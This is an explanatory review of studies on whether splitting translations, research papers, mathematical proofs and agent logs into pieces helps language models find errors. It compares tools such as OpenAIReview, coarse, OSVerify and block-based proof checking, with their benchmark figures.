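Nobody appears to have repeated Domhan and Zhu's comparison using models released in 2026. The closest study, by Tan and colleagues, includes GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The researchers had models revise translations of literary texts in documents of about 2,000 words. Each model was always given the full source and translation, and revised the translation either all in one reply or one segment at a time.

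In the first round, GPT-4o changed 18% of the tokens when it revised by segment, but only 1.2% when it revised the whole document at once. GPT-5.2 changed 28% and 26%, respectively. At this length, at least one newer model edits a whole document almost as heavily as it edits separate segments.

That is encouraging for whole-document review, but revising is a different task from listing errors. A model that revises a document has to write out the whole text, so a tendency to write short lists doesn't affect it. Many of the changes were also matters of taste. Human annotators rated GPT-5.2's revisions higher than its first drafts on style and terminology, but slightly lower on accuracy.

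Long replies still caused trouble for a 2026 model in another translation task. In *When Do Agents Help?*, Metzger (2026) gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ten Buddhist discourses in Pāli, already divided into short segments, and a continuous English translation of each. The model had to match every segment with its English wording. This task is alignment rather than error detection, but the reply also gets longer with the text because it has to reproduce the entire translation.

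The model recovered 71.5% of the matches human editors made when it was given each discourse in a single call, and 93.4% when it was given chunks of about 850 words. Most of the difference came from the three longest discourses, and on one of them the reply exceeded a limit of 65,536 tokens.

Shorter texts may not be the only reason for the improvement. Metzger used the editors' alignment to find the right English for each chunk, which is impossible for a text that hasn't been aligned yet. The chunks also left out translator's notes that belonged to distant parts of the discourse.

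In the part of the study that involved review, Metzger let Muse Spark work as an agent, with tools and as many calls as it needed, and had another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, check the result against the complete texts and request corrections. On the whole discourses, this raised recovery from 84.3% to 92.1% without losing any correct matches. In one discourse, the reviewer noticed that the English for 63 consecutive segments had shifted by one place. A reader can easily see such an error by comparing any affected segment with its translation. On a separate set of shorter texts, where the agent had left few large errors, review gained 16 matches and lost 13, out of 9,833.

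## Reviewing research papers passage by passage

A reviewer can usually check a translated sentence against its source, but a passage in a research paper may depend on a definition from thirty pages earlier. OpenAIReview, an open-source tool from the Chicago Human+AI Lab (not the company OpenAI), handles this by keeping a running summary of the paper. In June 2026 its developers published a benchmark of papers with planted errors, comparing OpenAIReview with a single whole-document prompt and with 'coarse, another open-source system that divides papers differently.

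### How the two systems divide a paper

OpenAIReview first joins neighbouring paragraphs into passages of up to about 8,000 characters, or two to three pages. It then sends the model each passage along with the five before it, the two after it and the running summary. The prompt lists eight things to check, including wrong formulas, symbols that conflict with their earlier definitions and claims that go beyond the evidence. It also tells the model to ignore sentences cut off at the edge of a passage and notation that the summary doesn't cover yet, because these would otherwise cause many false alarms.

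A second call then adds the passage's new definitions, equations, theorems, assumptions and main claims to the summary. The summary can be up to 4,000 tokens long, or a tenth of the paper's length if that is more. After the last passage, one more call merges the comments that describe the same problem.

Suppose a paper defines σ as a standard deviation on page 3 and uses it as a variance on page 35. A reviewer that sees only page 35 has no reason to object. In OpenAIReview, the definition from page 3 should be in the summary, so the reviewer can notice the conflict. This works only for facts in the summary, and the summary prompt excludes proof details and experimental results. A reviewer relying on such a summary could easily miss the two conflicting figures on pages 12 and 38 of the heat pump report.

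The summary also matters less for short papers. Eight passages of 8,000 characters fill roughly 20 pages, so for a paper of that length, most calls already include most of the text. OpenAIReview then works much like Domhan and Zhu's Focus Sentence Prompting, which gives the reviewer the whole text but asks it to report on one part.

coarse has no running summary. *coarse.ink*, an outside summary of the project, lists ten stages. One agent (a model call with its own assignment) reads the paper for its overall argument, and another looks for missing parts. Separate agents then review the sections in parallel, so none of them can use notes from earlier sections. Proofs get an extra check. A later stage compares sections with each other, for example the results with the discussion. An editorial filter then removes duplicate, contradictory and weak comments, and a last check confirms that the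 quotations appear in the paper.

### Planting errors in 74 papers

The developers took 74 papers from eight fields on the preprint server arXiv, ranging from pure mathematics and complexity theory to particle physics, genomics and econometrics. They had a model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, write four kinds of error into them:

- Surface errors change a formula, for example by flipping a sign or shifting an index.
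- Claim errors make a statement false, for example by dropping a condition that a theorem needs.
- Reasoning errors break a proof. One example covers only the case x > 0 and then draws a conclusion about all x.
- Experimental errors misread a result or spoil a study's design, for example by treating a p-value of 0.20 as strong evidence.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then removed changes that looked like typos or left the text correct, and 3,365 errors remained, a median of 46 per paper. The developers seem to have put each kind of error into its own copy of the paper, which would mean about 15 errors per copy. One developer checked a sample of 40 errors by hand and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors.

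A reviewer got credit for an error only if it quoted the altered text and a judge model agreed that its explanation described the right problem. A reviewer that noticed a contradiction but quoted the unaltered passage instead got no credit, so the scoring may undercount the interaction errors that reviewers caught.

The two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, cost too much to run on every paper, so the developers compared all six models on 24 papers, three from each field. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors when given the whole paper in one prompt and 71.6% in OpenAIReview. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheaper model, went from 31.0% to 55.8%. In 'coarse, DeepSeek found 20.7%, and every other model the developers tried there also did worse than with the single prompt.

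Dividing a paper into sections is therefore not enough to raise recall. The developers point out that 'coarse picks out the most important problems instead of listing every one. On the corrupted papers, it wrote only about a fifth as many comments as OpenAIReview, though with a weaker model. But on ordinary conference papers, DeepSeek wrote about 18 comments per paper in 'coarse, more than it wrote in OpenAIReview. The developers didn't test 'coarse without its editorial filter, so it isn't clear whether the section agents missed the errors or the filter removed them.

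OpenAIReview has higher recall but costs more to run than the single prompt. In a related test on 74 conference papers, running the two strongest models cost a total of \$177 with OpenAIReview and \$27 with the single prompt, or about \$1.20 and \$0.18 per review.

### Which errors OpenAIReview found

The gains with GPT-5.5 varied a lot by kind of error.

| Kind of error | Whole paper, one prompt | OpenAIReview | Gain in points |
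|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | 67.0% | 85.2% | 18.2 |
| Claim | 67.0% | 83.3% | 16.3 |
| Reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% | 10.0 |
| Surface | 45.8% | 47.3% | 1.5 |
| All errors | 59.8% | 71.6% | 11.8 |

The figures for reasoning errors rest on very little data. The figures and their margins of error exactly match a sample of 20 errors in two papers, 14 in one and 6 in the other. If so, the ten-point gain means OpenAIReview found 14 of the 20 errors and the single prompt found 12.

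The introduction to the developers' paper gives a much larger gain for reasoning errors, from 36.8% to 68.4%. These figures match neither GPT-5.5's results above nor the combined results for the four cheaper models on all 74 papers, which rose from 38.1% to 54.4%. They are consistent with catching 7 and then 13 of 19 errors, so they probably come from another small set of runs.

The surface result is also uncertain. OpenAIReview's 95% confidence interval for surface errors runs from about 34% to 61%, which is consistent with either a real gain or a loss. In one field, mathematics, the single prompt had higher recall, finding 23 of 29 errors (79.3%) against 18 (62.1%).

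### The running summary or the longer list

The developers suggest that the running summary explains the pattern. They reason that a reviewer needs context to judge a claim or an argument but can spot a wrong sign from the equation alone.

Some details of the benchmark don't fit this account. The summary leaves out experimental results, yet experimental errors showed the largest gain. Many of these errors are local. For example, anyone who knows statistics can see that a p-value of 0.20 isn't strong evidence. Surface errors are less local than the developers' description implies, because the filtering step was supposed to keep a changed symbol or number only if it disagreed with how the same quantity appeared elsewhere in the paper. A record of earlier definitions and equations should help catch those disagreements.

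The sharp contrast between surface errors and the other three kinds also disappears with the four cheaper models. Across all 74 papers, they found 825 surface errors with the single prompt and 1,314 with OpenAIReview, an increase of 59%. For the other three kinds combined, the count rose 69%, from 1,717 to 2,900. Counts are safer than detection rates here because the published totals for each kind of error fall short of the overall totals, leaving out about 1,900 errors that the models missed with the single prompt and about 1,000 that they missed with OpenAIReview.

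A simpler explanation is that OpenAIReview writes longer lists. It averaged 19 comments per paper, compared with 3.7 for the single prompt, and its developers call this its main advantage. A reviewer that stops after four comments can't report most of the errors in a copy that contains 15. GPT-5.5 presumably wrote more comments than average, since it found about 60% of the errors. Short replies are a likely cause of missed errors in translations too. Few real papers contain 15 serious errors of one kind, so a short list probably does less harm in ordinary use than in this benchmark.

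Separating the two explanations requires an ablation, a test that removes one component and leaves the rest alone. The benchmark doesn't include one for the running summary. *AI-assisted Reviewing is Necessary and Should be Open* (Tan, 2026) describes the closest thing, a small test from the tool's development. The test used Claude Opus 4.5 and four papers on which Refine, a commercial AI reviewer, had already made 52 comments. A judge model counted how many of those comments each method reproduced.

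| Method | Comments written | Refine comments matched | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole paper, one prompt | 23 | 0 of 52 | \$0.30 |
| Passages, no running summary | 211 | 8 of 52 | \$1 |
| Passages with running summary, before merging | 247 | 23 of 52 | \$4 |
| Passages with running summary, after merging | 68 | 13 of 52 | \$4 |

The version without a summary still shows the model the text around each passage, according to OpenAIReview's package page, *AI-powered academic paper reviewer*. The summary therefore seems to be the main difference between the second and third rows. Adding it produced only 17% more comments but nearly three times as many matches, so the longer list can't explain the increase in matches. Tan concludes that the summary lets the model catch inconsistencies that span many pages.

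That is the best evidence for the running summary, but it is limited. The test covered only four papers and measured agreement with Refine, the AI tool that inspired OpenAIReview. The single prompt matched none of Refine's comments, whereas in the later benchmark GPT-5.5 found about 60% of the planted errors with a single prompt. The two tests used different models, but the gap is so wide that agreement with Refine is probably a poor measure of how well a method finds errors.

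Both explanations are probably partly right. The longer lists may well account for most of the gain in the benchmark, and the summary may matter more in papers too long for the surrounding passages to cover. Testing this would require rerunning the benchmark without the summary, and repeating the whole-document prompt until it produced as many comments as OpenAIReview. Extra attempts do help by themselves. When the developers pooled the errors that any of the six models found with OpenAIReview, recall reached 83.3%, almost 12 points above GPT-5.5 alone.

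### False alarms and criticisms of the whole paper

The benchmark didn't measure precision. When a reviewer objected to a passage the developers hadn't changed, it might have raised a false alarm or found a real flaw in the original paper, and only an expert could tell which.

Votes on OpenAIReview's public website give some idea of how often users find its comments wrong. The developers analysed 1,360 reviews from the site, all written with Claude Opus 4.6. Users voted on 690 of the 27,587 comments, 407 in favour and 283 against. The developers had a model sort the downvoted comments by the likely reason. It classified 109 as false alarms, 49 as trivial points, 43 as demands for unnecessary detail and 63 as apparently correct. The developers checked 26 of these labels and agreed with 23.

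Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, and probably not on a random selection, so these numbers don't give a false-alarm rate. But an average review contained about 20 comments, so even if only one in ten were wrong, authors would face about two false alarms per paper.

Some evidence suggests that the comments are not mostly noise. The developers paired stronger conference papers with weaker ones, judging strength by signs such as acceptance, citations and review scores. GPT-5.5 running in OpenAIReview wrote more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of the pairs. Commenting at random would have given a figure of around 50%.

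The developers also compared AI comments with the official human reviews of 70 conference papers. Humans wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as the complaint that a method merely combined two existing models. On average, human reviewers raised nine such concerns per paper that none of the AI systems mentioned.

Reviewing passage by passage leaves little room for criticism like this. OpenAIReview adds a paragraph of overall feedback, but the model writes it from only the first 8,000 characters of the paper. Splitting can't be the only cause, though, because the comparison included 'coarse, which has an agent that reads for the overall argument. Judging whether an idea is new also takes knowledge of other papers, which a reviewer can't get from the paper under review, no matter how it is split.

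### What merging removes

In Tan's test, merging cut the list from 247 comments to 68 and the matches from 23 to 13. If merging had removed only duplicates, all 23 matches would have remained. This is the merging loss that Xu and colleagues describe. OpenAIReview merges comments by default, but its developers used the unmerged comments for their main benchmark results, so the 71.6% recall is for a longer list than a user normally gets. The developers don't report recall after merging.

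In *Transcribe, Then Reason*, Li and Shi (2026) found much larger merging losses in a related task. They use "review" to mean a complete and faithful account of a source, so their models were not looking for errors. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro ten recordings and ten papers and checked its accounts against about fifty facts from each source. Accounts written in a single call covered 65% of the facts on average.

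The model had little trouble reading the material. When Li and Shi asked it to transcribe the same sources, its transcripts contained 361 of the 362 facts missing from its accounts. Giving it more room to reason before writing made almost no difference. Average coverage rose to 77% when it first transcribed the source and then wrote the account from the transcript in a separate call. The facts came from transcripts by the same model, which may inflate this result, but coverage changed in the same direction on the four sources where Li and Shi used an independent transcript.

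An account of about 2,000 words still couldn't cover everything in a hundred pages, so Li and Shi split the transcript into sections, had the model write about each one and joined the results end to end. On a 104-page NASA report about heat pipes, this raised coverage from 78% to 94%, but the number of unsupported statements also rose, from 11 to 16. When the model merged the section accounts into one text instead, coverage fell to 58%. On two other long papers, coverage after merging was only 10% and 12%.

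Heavy losses did not occur in every case. Claude Opus 4.7 covered 98% of the facts about heat pipes after merging and 94% without merging, although each figure comes from a single run.

Repeated runs also weakened the case for splitting. Li and Shi ran the split version five times on each of three recent survey papers, and withdrew their claim of a gain on the one about physics in very strong magnetic fields. The gain on a survey of solar cells also disappears, since coverage averaged 83% over five runs with splitting and 84% over five without. Li and Shi still count that survey as a success because they compare the 83% with a single earlier run without splitting, which covered 74%. The clearest improvement was on a survey of fairness in AI, where coverage rose from 36% to 50%, but unsupported statements also doubled, from about 16 to 32.

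Li and Shi attribute the added unsupported statements to context lost at section boundaries. That is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. The increase could also come from covering more facts, since an account that does so contains more statements that could be wrong.

A model that no longer sees the original pages may also fill gaps from memory. The heat pipe transcript referred only to "Reference 2 (Cotter)", but Claude's account gave the year 1965 and a report number, neither of which was in the source. A reviewer that relies on a running summary runs a similar risk. If its notes on a definition from page 3 are vague, it may judge page 35 by how other papers use the term.

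## Checking mathematical proofs in parts

A single wrong step can invalidate an entire proof because everything after it may depend on it, while a wrong passage in a research paper usually leaves the rest intact. A reviewer that judges 29 of a proof's 30 steps correctly but misses the faulty one still accepts an invalid proof.

Steps can also depend on each other from many pages apart. Suppose a proof divides both sides of an equation by *x* on page 9. This is valid only if the proof has already shown, say on page 2, that *x* isn't zero. A reviewer that sees only page 9 has to guess whether it has, and may raise a false alarm or miss an error.

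Because a proof is valid or invalid as a whole, most tests of proof reviewers score the final verdict. They measure the share of invalid proofs the reviewer rejects and the share of valid proofs it wrongly rejects. Both numbers are needed, since a reviewer can catch every invalid proof by rejecting everything.

### Rejecting a proof on any objection

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) have a model check a proof several times and reject the proof if any check finds a serious error. This works better than a majority vote when errors are hard to spot. If each check independently has a 30% chance of finding a subtle error, then with twelve checks there is about a 4% chance that most of them find it and about a 99% chance that at least one does. The rule also lets false alarms accumulate over repeated checks, as they do over many pieces.

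In the researchers' tests, majority voting brought almost no improvement, while rejecting on any objection kept improving as they added checks.

The simplest version repeats the same check of the whole proof. In the progressive version, the reviewer also starts with the whole proof, but if it finds nothing, the system cuts the proof in half and asks about each half, then about each quarter. It stops after any round that turns up an error. With $n$ rounds, the number of checks is at most

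$$1+2+4+\dots+2^{n-1}=2^n-1$$

In every check, the reviewer sees the problem and the complete proof. The later prompts also include one part of the proof and ask the reviewer to check only that part, much as in Focus Sentence Prompting.

On 1,000 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, GPT-5-mini rejected about 66% of the invalid proofs with a single check and 82% with three progressive rounds. The share of valid proofs it wrongly rejected rose from 8% to 15%.

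Splitting explains only part of this gain, because the progressive version also makes more checks. On a subset of 300 solutions, Huang and colleagues compared three progressive rounds with twelve checks of the whole proof. They scored each method by the harmonic mean of the share of invalid proofs rejected and the share of valid proofs accepted. The whole-proof checks scored 0.87 and the progressive rounds 0.85, but the progressive rounds cost a fifth as much. Some of that saving comes from stopping early, which a series of whole-proof checks could also do. With a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the progressive version scored slightly higher (0.79 against 0.77) and cost less than a third as much.

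Some of the rejected proofs that the benchmark counted as correct were invalid. Huang and colleagues read 20 such proofs that GPT-5 had rejected. In nine of them, GPT-5 had found a critical error that the graders had overlooked. In another nine it had found a minor error, and in two its objection was nonsense. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense.

These are the researchers' own judgments, and some cases are not clear-cut. In one published example, GPT-5 found a sign error in a proof that had received full marks. Huang and colleagues suggest taking off a point or two, although the error cancelled out and didn't affect the result.

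### Rewriting a proof as self-contained blocks

Software such as Lean can verify formal proofs mechanically because they state every assumption and give each step a single precise meaning. But translating research mathematics into a formal language can take experts months or years. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, borrow the structure of formal proofs but keep ordinary mathematical prose.

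First, a model rewrites the proof as a series of blocks, each with premises, a conclusion and a proof of that conclusion. A block can inherit assumptions from its section and rely on the conclusions of other blocks, as long as these dependencies aren't circular.

A reviewer then judges each block in a separate call. It sees the block, all the premises that apply to it, and the statements of the blocks it relies on, which the reviewer takes as proven. It doesn't see the proofs of those other blocks or the original text. A final call, the calibrator, compares the objections with the original proof, discards those caused only by the rewriting, and gives the verdict.

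In the example of dividing by *x*, the block containing the division would also include the premise that *x* isn't zero, so the reviewer wouldn't have to see page 2.

A flawed solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shows how this can turn an interaction error into a local one. An early part of the solution proved that a set *S* cannot contain both a number *d* and −*d*. A later lemma used this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in *S* have the same sign, which doesn't follow. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. In the rewritten version, the lemma came with the exact statement it relied on, and the reviewer caught the mismatch.

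The amount of text in each check also stays roughly constant as proofs get longer. Suppose no premises, conclusion or proof in a block exceed $L$ characters, and no block inherits assumptions from more than $D$ levels above it. Barkallah and colleagues prove that the text needed for one check then grows at most in proportion to

$$L\,(L+D+1)$$

The number of blocks doesn't appear in this formula. A proof twice as long needs about twice as many checks of the same size, so the total work doubles, whereas with Focus Sentence Prompting it would quadruple. This result depends on a model being able to rewrite the proof into short blocks. In tests on olympiad solutions it mostly could, since the checks didn't get larger as the proofs got longer.

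Barkallah and colleagues compared their block method with a single prompt about the whole proof, running each up to eight times and pooling the findings. One test used Hard2Verify, a set of 200 model-written solutions to competition problems, with every faulty step marked by experts. After eight runs, GPT-5.4 mini found around 90% of the faulty steps with either method, but wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof with the block method. On research papers whose authors had later corrected an error, the block method found more of the known errors, though both methods missed roughly 40% of them.

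The most detailed test used 16 attempted proofs of research-level problems, in which mathematicians had found 24 errors. A reviewer got credit for an error only by locating it and explaining it correctly. In a single run, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors with blocks and 54% without them, at nearly the same precision (77% and 76%). The difference is about three errors, which is encouraging but far from conclusive.

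### False alarms from isolated blocks

The objections to individual blocks are too unreliable to use directly. When Barkallah and colleagues treated every objection as a real error, the block method did worse than the single prompt.

The calibrator is therefore essential. Besides filtering the errors that the block reviewers report, it sees the entire original solution, grades every step again, and can add errors they missed. In effect, it reviews the whole document, starting from a list of suspected errors.

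Rewriting the proof can cause false alarms by dropping an assumption or strengthening a claim. It can also hide a real error by repairing it. The instructions forbid both kinds of change, and a separate check compares the blocks with the original and sends them back if they differ. Removing that check made the results only slightly worse.

Barkallah and colleagues also tried splitting the original solution without rewriting it, with one call per step. GPT-5.4 mini had lower recall and precision when given only the problem and one step than when also given the full solution. Part of the drop in recall occurs because Hard2Verify counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, and a reviewer given only that step can't see the mistake.

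Judging one step per call, even with the full solution in view, found fewer errors than judging the whole proof in one call, although its objections were more often right. The step-by-step review needed six runs, or about 56 calls, to match the recall of one whole-proof call. Domhan and Zhu found the opposite for translations, where asking about one sentence at a time produced far longer lists of errors. A likely reason is that the whole-proof prompt for Hard2Verify already requires a verdict on every numbered step, so the reviewer can't stop after a few findings. The solutions also averaged only about nine steps, so length probably did little harm.

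The reviewer did better when it received the rewritten proof alongside the original in a single call than when it received the original alone, though not as well as when it checked the blocks separately. Making the premises explicit therefore seems useful even without splitting the proof.

### Finding errors first and confirming them later

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, use separate model calls to search for errors and to confirm them. Their system, OSVerify, is meant for use when models produce many attempted proofs, few are valid, and experts must read every proof the reviewer accepts. It is designed to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while wrongly rejecting no more than a set share of the valid ones, such as 5%.

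Let $p$ be the share of attempts that are valid, $r$ the share of invalid proofs that the reviewer rejects, and $f$ the share of valid proofs that it loses. For every valid proof that gets through, the experts read on average

$$1+\frac{(1-p)(1-r)}{p\,(1-f)}$$

proofs. If 1% of attempts are valid and the reviewer loses 5% of those, raising $r$ from 38.4% to 70.4% cuts the reading from about 65 proofs to about 32.

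OSVerify starts by having the model split the proof at a suitable boundary into two consecutive parts, which don't have to be equal. The model then splits each part in two again, until it reaches a maximum depth or decides that a part is too small to divide. At the standard depth of two, this gives up to seven pieces: the whole proof, its two parts and their four subparts.

A model acting as proposer searches for errors in each of these pieces and in the whole proof. It always sees the problem and the complete proof, along with the piece it should focus on. It may report that the answer is incomplete only when it searches the whole proof, because a quarter of a proof will nearly always look incomplete. An answer is incomplete if, for example, it gives only some solutions when the problem asks for all of them.

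The system merges identical proposed errors, then passes each remaining one to a validator separately, along with the problem, the complete proof and the piece in question. The validator classifies each error as not real, minor or substantial, and repeats this judgment for a total of 16 times per error.

For a problem $x$ and a proof $y$, let $G(x,y)$ be the set of proposed errors and $p(x,y,e)$ the share of votes that call error $e$ substantial. The score of the proof is the maximum over all proposed errors:

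$$s(x,y)=\max_{e\in G(x,y)} p(x,y,e)$$

If the proposer finds no errors, the score is zero. OSVerify rejects the proof if the score reaches a chosen threshold. If three proposed errors get 2, 5 and 15 votes out of 16, the score is the highest share, 15/16. The two weak proposals don't lower it, because one real error is enough to make a proof invalid. But any additional proposal might raise the score, so a longer list also gives OSVerify more chances to reject a valid proof by mistake.

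The design assumes that confirming a specific error is easier than judging a whole proof. Nie and colleagues tested this on research-level proofs with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They measured how often the model gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, where guessing would give 0.5. The result was 0.68 for whole proofs and 0.90 for proposed errors. The two tasks aren't quite comparable, because people labelled the proofs, while another model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which proposed errors were real. The validator also starts from the proposer's list, so its score doesn't account for errors the proposer missed.

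### Results when few valid proofs are lost

The main comparison is between OSVerify and 16 votes on the whole proof. Nie and colleagues used older and weaker models to imitate problems too hard for the reviewer to solve reliably. The percentages below are the shares of invalid proofs that gpt-oss-120b rejected while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones.

| Test set | Invalid proofs | Valid proofs | Votes on whole proof | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
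|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 58 | 50 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 163 | 37 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 59 | 35 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Putnam100 and Hard2Verify contain competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains research problems. GPT-5-mini also did better with OSVerify on all three sets, though by less than three points on Hard2Verify.

More votes on the whole proof would not have closed the gap, since going from 16 to 64 votes barely changed the voting result on either Putnam100 or FirstProof-Eval. With about 128,000 tokens per proof on Putnam100, voting reached 41.4% and OSVerify reached 86.2%. However, the OSVerify figure uses the best combination of depth and votes, which Nie and colleagues chose based on the same proofs.

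The rejection thresholds were also chosen on the proofs used for testing, which makes both methods look better than they should. There are so few valid proofs that the 5% limit on rejecting them allows only two such errors on Putnam100 and one on each of the other sets, so a single proof can shift the threshold a lot. With the untrained validator, OSVerify couldn't reject any invalid proofs on Putnam100 without also rejecting a valid one.

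A smaller check suggests that the advantage is real. Nie and colleagues set the thresholds on 100 other valid Putnam proofs, again aiming to reject at most 5% of valid proofs. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid proofs in Putnam100 (78%) and 2 of the 50 valid ones. Voting rejected none, because even requiring a unanimous vote against a proof would not have met the 5% limit. The check covered only Putnam problems.

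The results also depend on how the solutions were labelled. Hard2Verify originally had 42 valid solutions, but Nie and colleagues found serious faults in five of them and relabelled those as invalid, which a human expert confirmed. In Putnam100, the valid proofs are official solutions and the invalid ones come from models, so differences in style might help a reviewer tell them apart. All the solutions in Hard2Verify come from models, and OSVerify's advantage there was smaller, at about 15 points.

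### How much of the gain comes from splitting

Nie and colleagues tested splitting by varying its maximum depth while keeping 16 votes per proposed error. The share of invalid proofs rejected rose with depth and then levelled off, and most of the gain came by depth two. The research-level proofs could be split further because they were much longer. For many Putnam proofs, the model stopped dividing before it reached the depth limit.

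This experiment probably overstates the effect of splitting. Depth two involves up to seven searches for errors and depth zero only one, and Nie and colleagues found that repeating the search of the whole proof also uncovers more errors. They don't report results for seven searches of the whole proof.

The validator's contribution is easier to isolate, because Nie and colleagues trained it while leaving the proposer unchanged. They used reinforcement learning on 1,687 proposed errors, each labeled by whether it justified rejecting the proof. On Putnam100, this raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 70.4% to 89.6%, with no change in how the system split the proofs. Training didn't help on Hard2Verify, because the untrained validator already rejected nearly all the invalid proofs in which the proposer had found an error, so further progress there would have to come from a better search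 for errors.

More votes per proposed error also helped when no valid proofs could be rejected. On FirstProof-Eval, with the depth fixed at two, going from 10 to 30 votes raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 38.7% to 56.5%.

Nie and colleagues also combined their validator with the block method of Barkallah and colleagues. On Hard2Verify, the block method with repeated votes rejected 89.6% of the invalid proofs under the 5% limit, which allows it to wrongly reject exactly one valid proof there. It rejected no invalid proofs when it wasn't allowed to reject any valid ones. A single valid proof that it repeatedly judged invalid could explain the drop. With the validator added, it rejected 94.4% of the invalid proofs under the 5% limit and 92.6% when it wasn't allowed to reject any valid ones.

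That is about ten points better than OSVerify achieved with its own search. Nie and colleagues warn that judging pieces in isolation can produce spurious objections, so they keep the complete proof in view. Their result suggests that searching isolated blocks can still work better, as long as a validator with the full proof checks the objections afterwards. This is one test on one set of competition problems, so it may not carry over to research papers.

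### Reviews of new research papers

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claim to solve a central problem in their area of mathematics, using stronger commercial models than in the benchmarks. They report that OSVerify found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 papers and that human experts confirmed them. The papers' main conclusions still hold after corrections.

The reviews suggest that OSVerify can find real errors in new research, but they don't describe the individual mistakes, count the false alarms or compare the system with a single prompt to the same models. They therefore don't show how much splitting or the validator contributed.

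They also report that OSVerify found a mistake in a draft about the Manin constant, a topic in number theory, after human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed it. Shurui Liu, one of OSVerify's developers, is also an author of the draft.

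## Finding the faulty step in an agent's log

Any serious error makes a proof invalid, but an AI agent can make several mistakes, repair them and still succeed. To explain a failure, a reviewer therefore has to find the mistake that caused it, which may not be the first or most obvious one in the log.

An agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Its log records its messages, tool calls and the results in order. Often several agents share a task, each with its own role, such as planner or checker, and the log includes their messages to each other. A conventional program often stops with an error message where it fails. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently, because an early bad decision may have no visible effect until many steps later.

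### A mistake at step 4 that shows at step 19

Suppose a team of agents has to order 40 heat pumps for a school from the cheapest supplier that can deliver by 1 September 2026. These are the main events in its 20-step log:

| Step | Agent | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Buyer | Opens a quote with the delivery date 03/09/2026 |
| 4 | Buyer | Notes that this supplier delivers on 9 March |
| 7 | Analyst | Adds up a rival quote wrongly |
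| 9 | Analyst | Corrects the sum |
| 12 | Planner | Picks the first supplier, the cheapest of three |
| 15 | Checker | Confirms the price and the number of units |
| 19 | Buyer | Receives a confirmation for delivery on 3 September |
| 20 | Buyer | Reports that the order is complete |

The delivery will be two days late. Step 4 looks harmless because 9 March is a plausible reading of the date, and only the confirmation at step 19 shows that this reading was wrong. The error at step 7 is easier to see but did not affect the outcome.

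Real logs contain similar cases. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed logs for *LongRCA Bench* and had people mark the step that caused each failure. In one log, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly room prices as the price of a two-night stay. The agent later checked the plan and corrected a mistake in the food and activity budget, but left the lodging total unchanged. In half of the logs, at least 48 more steps followed the marked error.

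### Three ways to read a log

Much of the research uses Who&When, a 2025 dataset of 184 logs of failed runs by teams of agents. Half of the logs have ten steps or fewer. Every log is labelled with the decisive error and the agent responsible for it. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the heat pump log, the decisive error is step 4, because with the right date the planner would have chosen another supplier.

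The work that introduced Who&When also compared three ways for a model to look for this step.

In whole-log reading, the model gets the entire log in one call and names the agent and step at fault. It can connect the confirmation at step 19 with the note at step 4, but it has to do so without being told to compare them.

In step-by-step reading, the model reads the log up to a certain step and judges whether that step is the decisive error. If not, the next call adds one more step, and the search ends at the first yes. On the heat pump log, the model would probably pass step 4 and stop at step 7, because the part it has read doesn't include the analyst's correction of the sum two steps later.

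In binary search, the model first sees the whole log and decides which half contains the decisive error. Each later call includes only the half just chosen, until one step is left. This takes about five calls for 20 steps. In the heat pump log, all the visible problems are in steps 11 to 20, so the model may choose that half and miss the error in step 4. Even if it correctly chooses steps 1 to 10, the next call no longer includes the confirmation, and nothing in those ten steps shows that the date is wrong. Binary search therefore works best when the faulty half looks faulty on its own. The halving methods for proofs avoid this problem by keeping the full proof in every call.

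The chance of a mistake also grows with each choice. If the model chooses the right half 80% of the time, it gets five choices in a row right only 33% of the time. The median log in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues has 145 steps and needs up to eight choices. The model would get all eight right only 17% of the time.

Step-by-step reading has a similar problem with false alarms. If the model stops at 5% of the harmless steps, it has an 86% chance of reaching step 4 but only about a 2% chance of reaching step 73.

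### The right agent or the right step

Deng and colleagues reran all three methods on Who&When with newer models. The table shows the percentage of logs for which each method named the right agent, named the exact step, or came within one step of it.

| Model and method | Agent | Exact step | Within one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, whole log | 62.5 | 17.9 | 46.7 |
| GLM-5.2, step by step | 46.7 | 27.2 | 41.3 |
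| GLM-5.2, binary search | 54.9 | 31.5 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whole log | 62.5 | 14.7 | 46.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, step by step | 45.7 | 22.3 | 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, binary search | 60.9 | 34.8 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, whole log | 62.0 | 15.8 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, step by step | 41.3 | 23.4 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, binary search | 64.1 | 37.5 | 49.5 |

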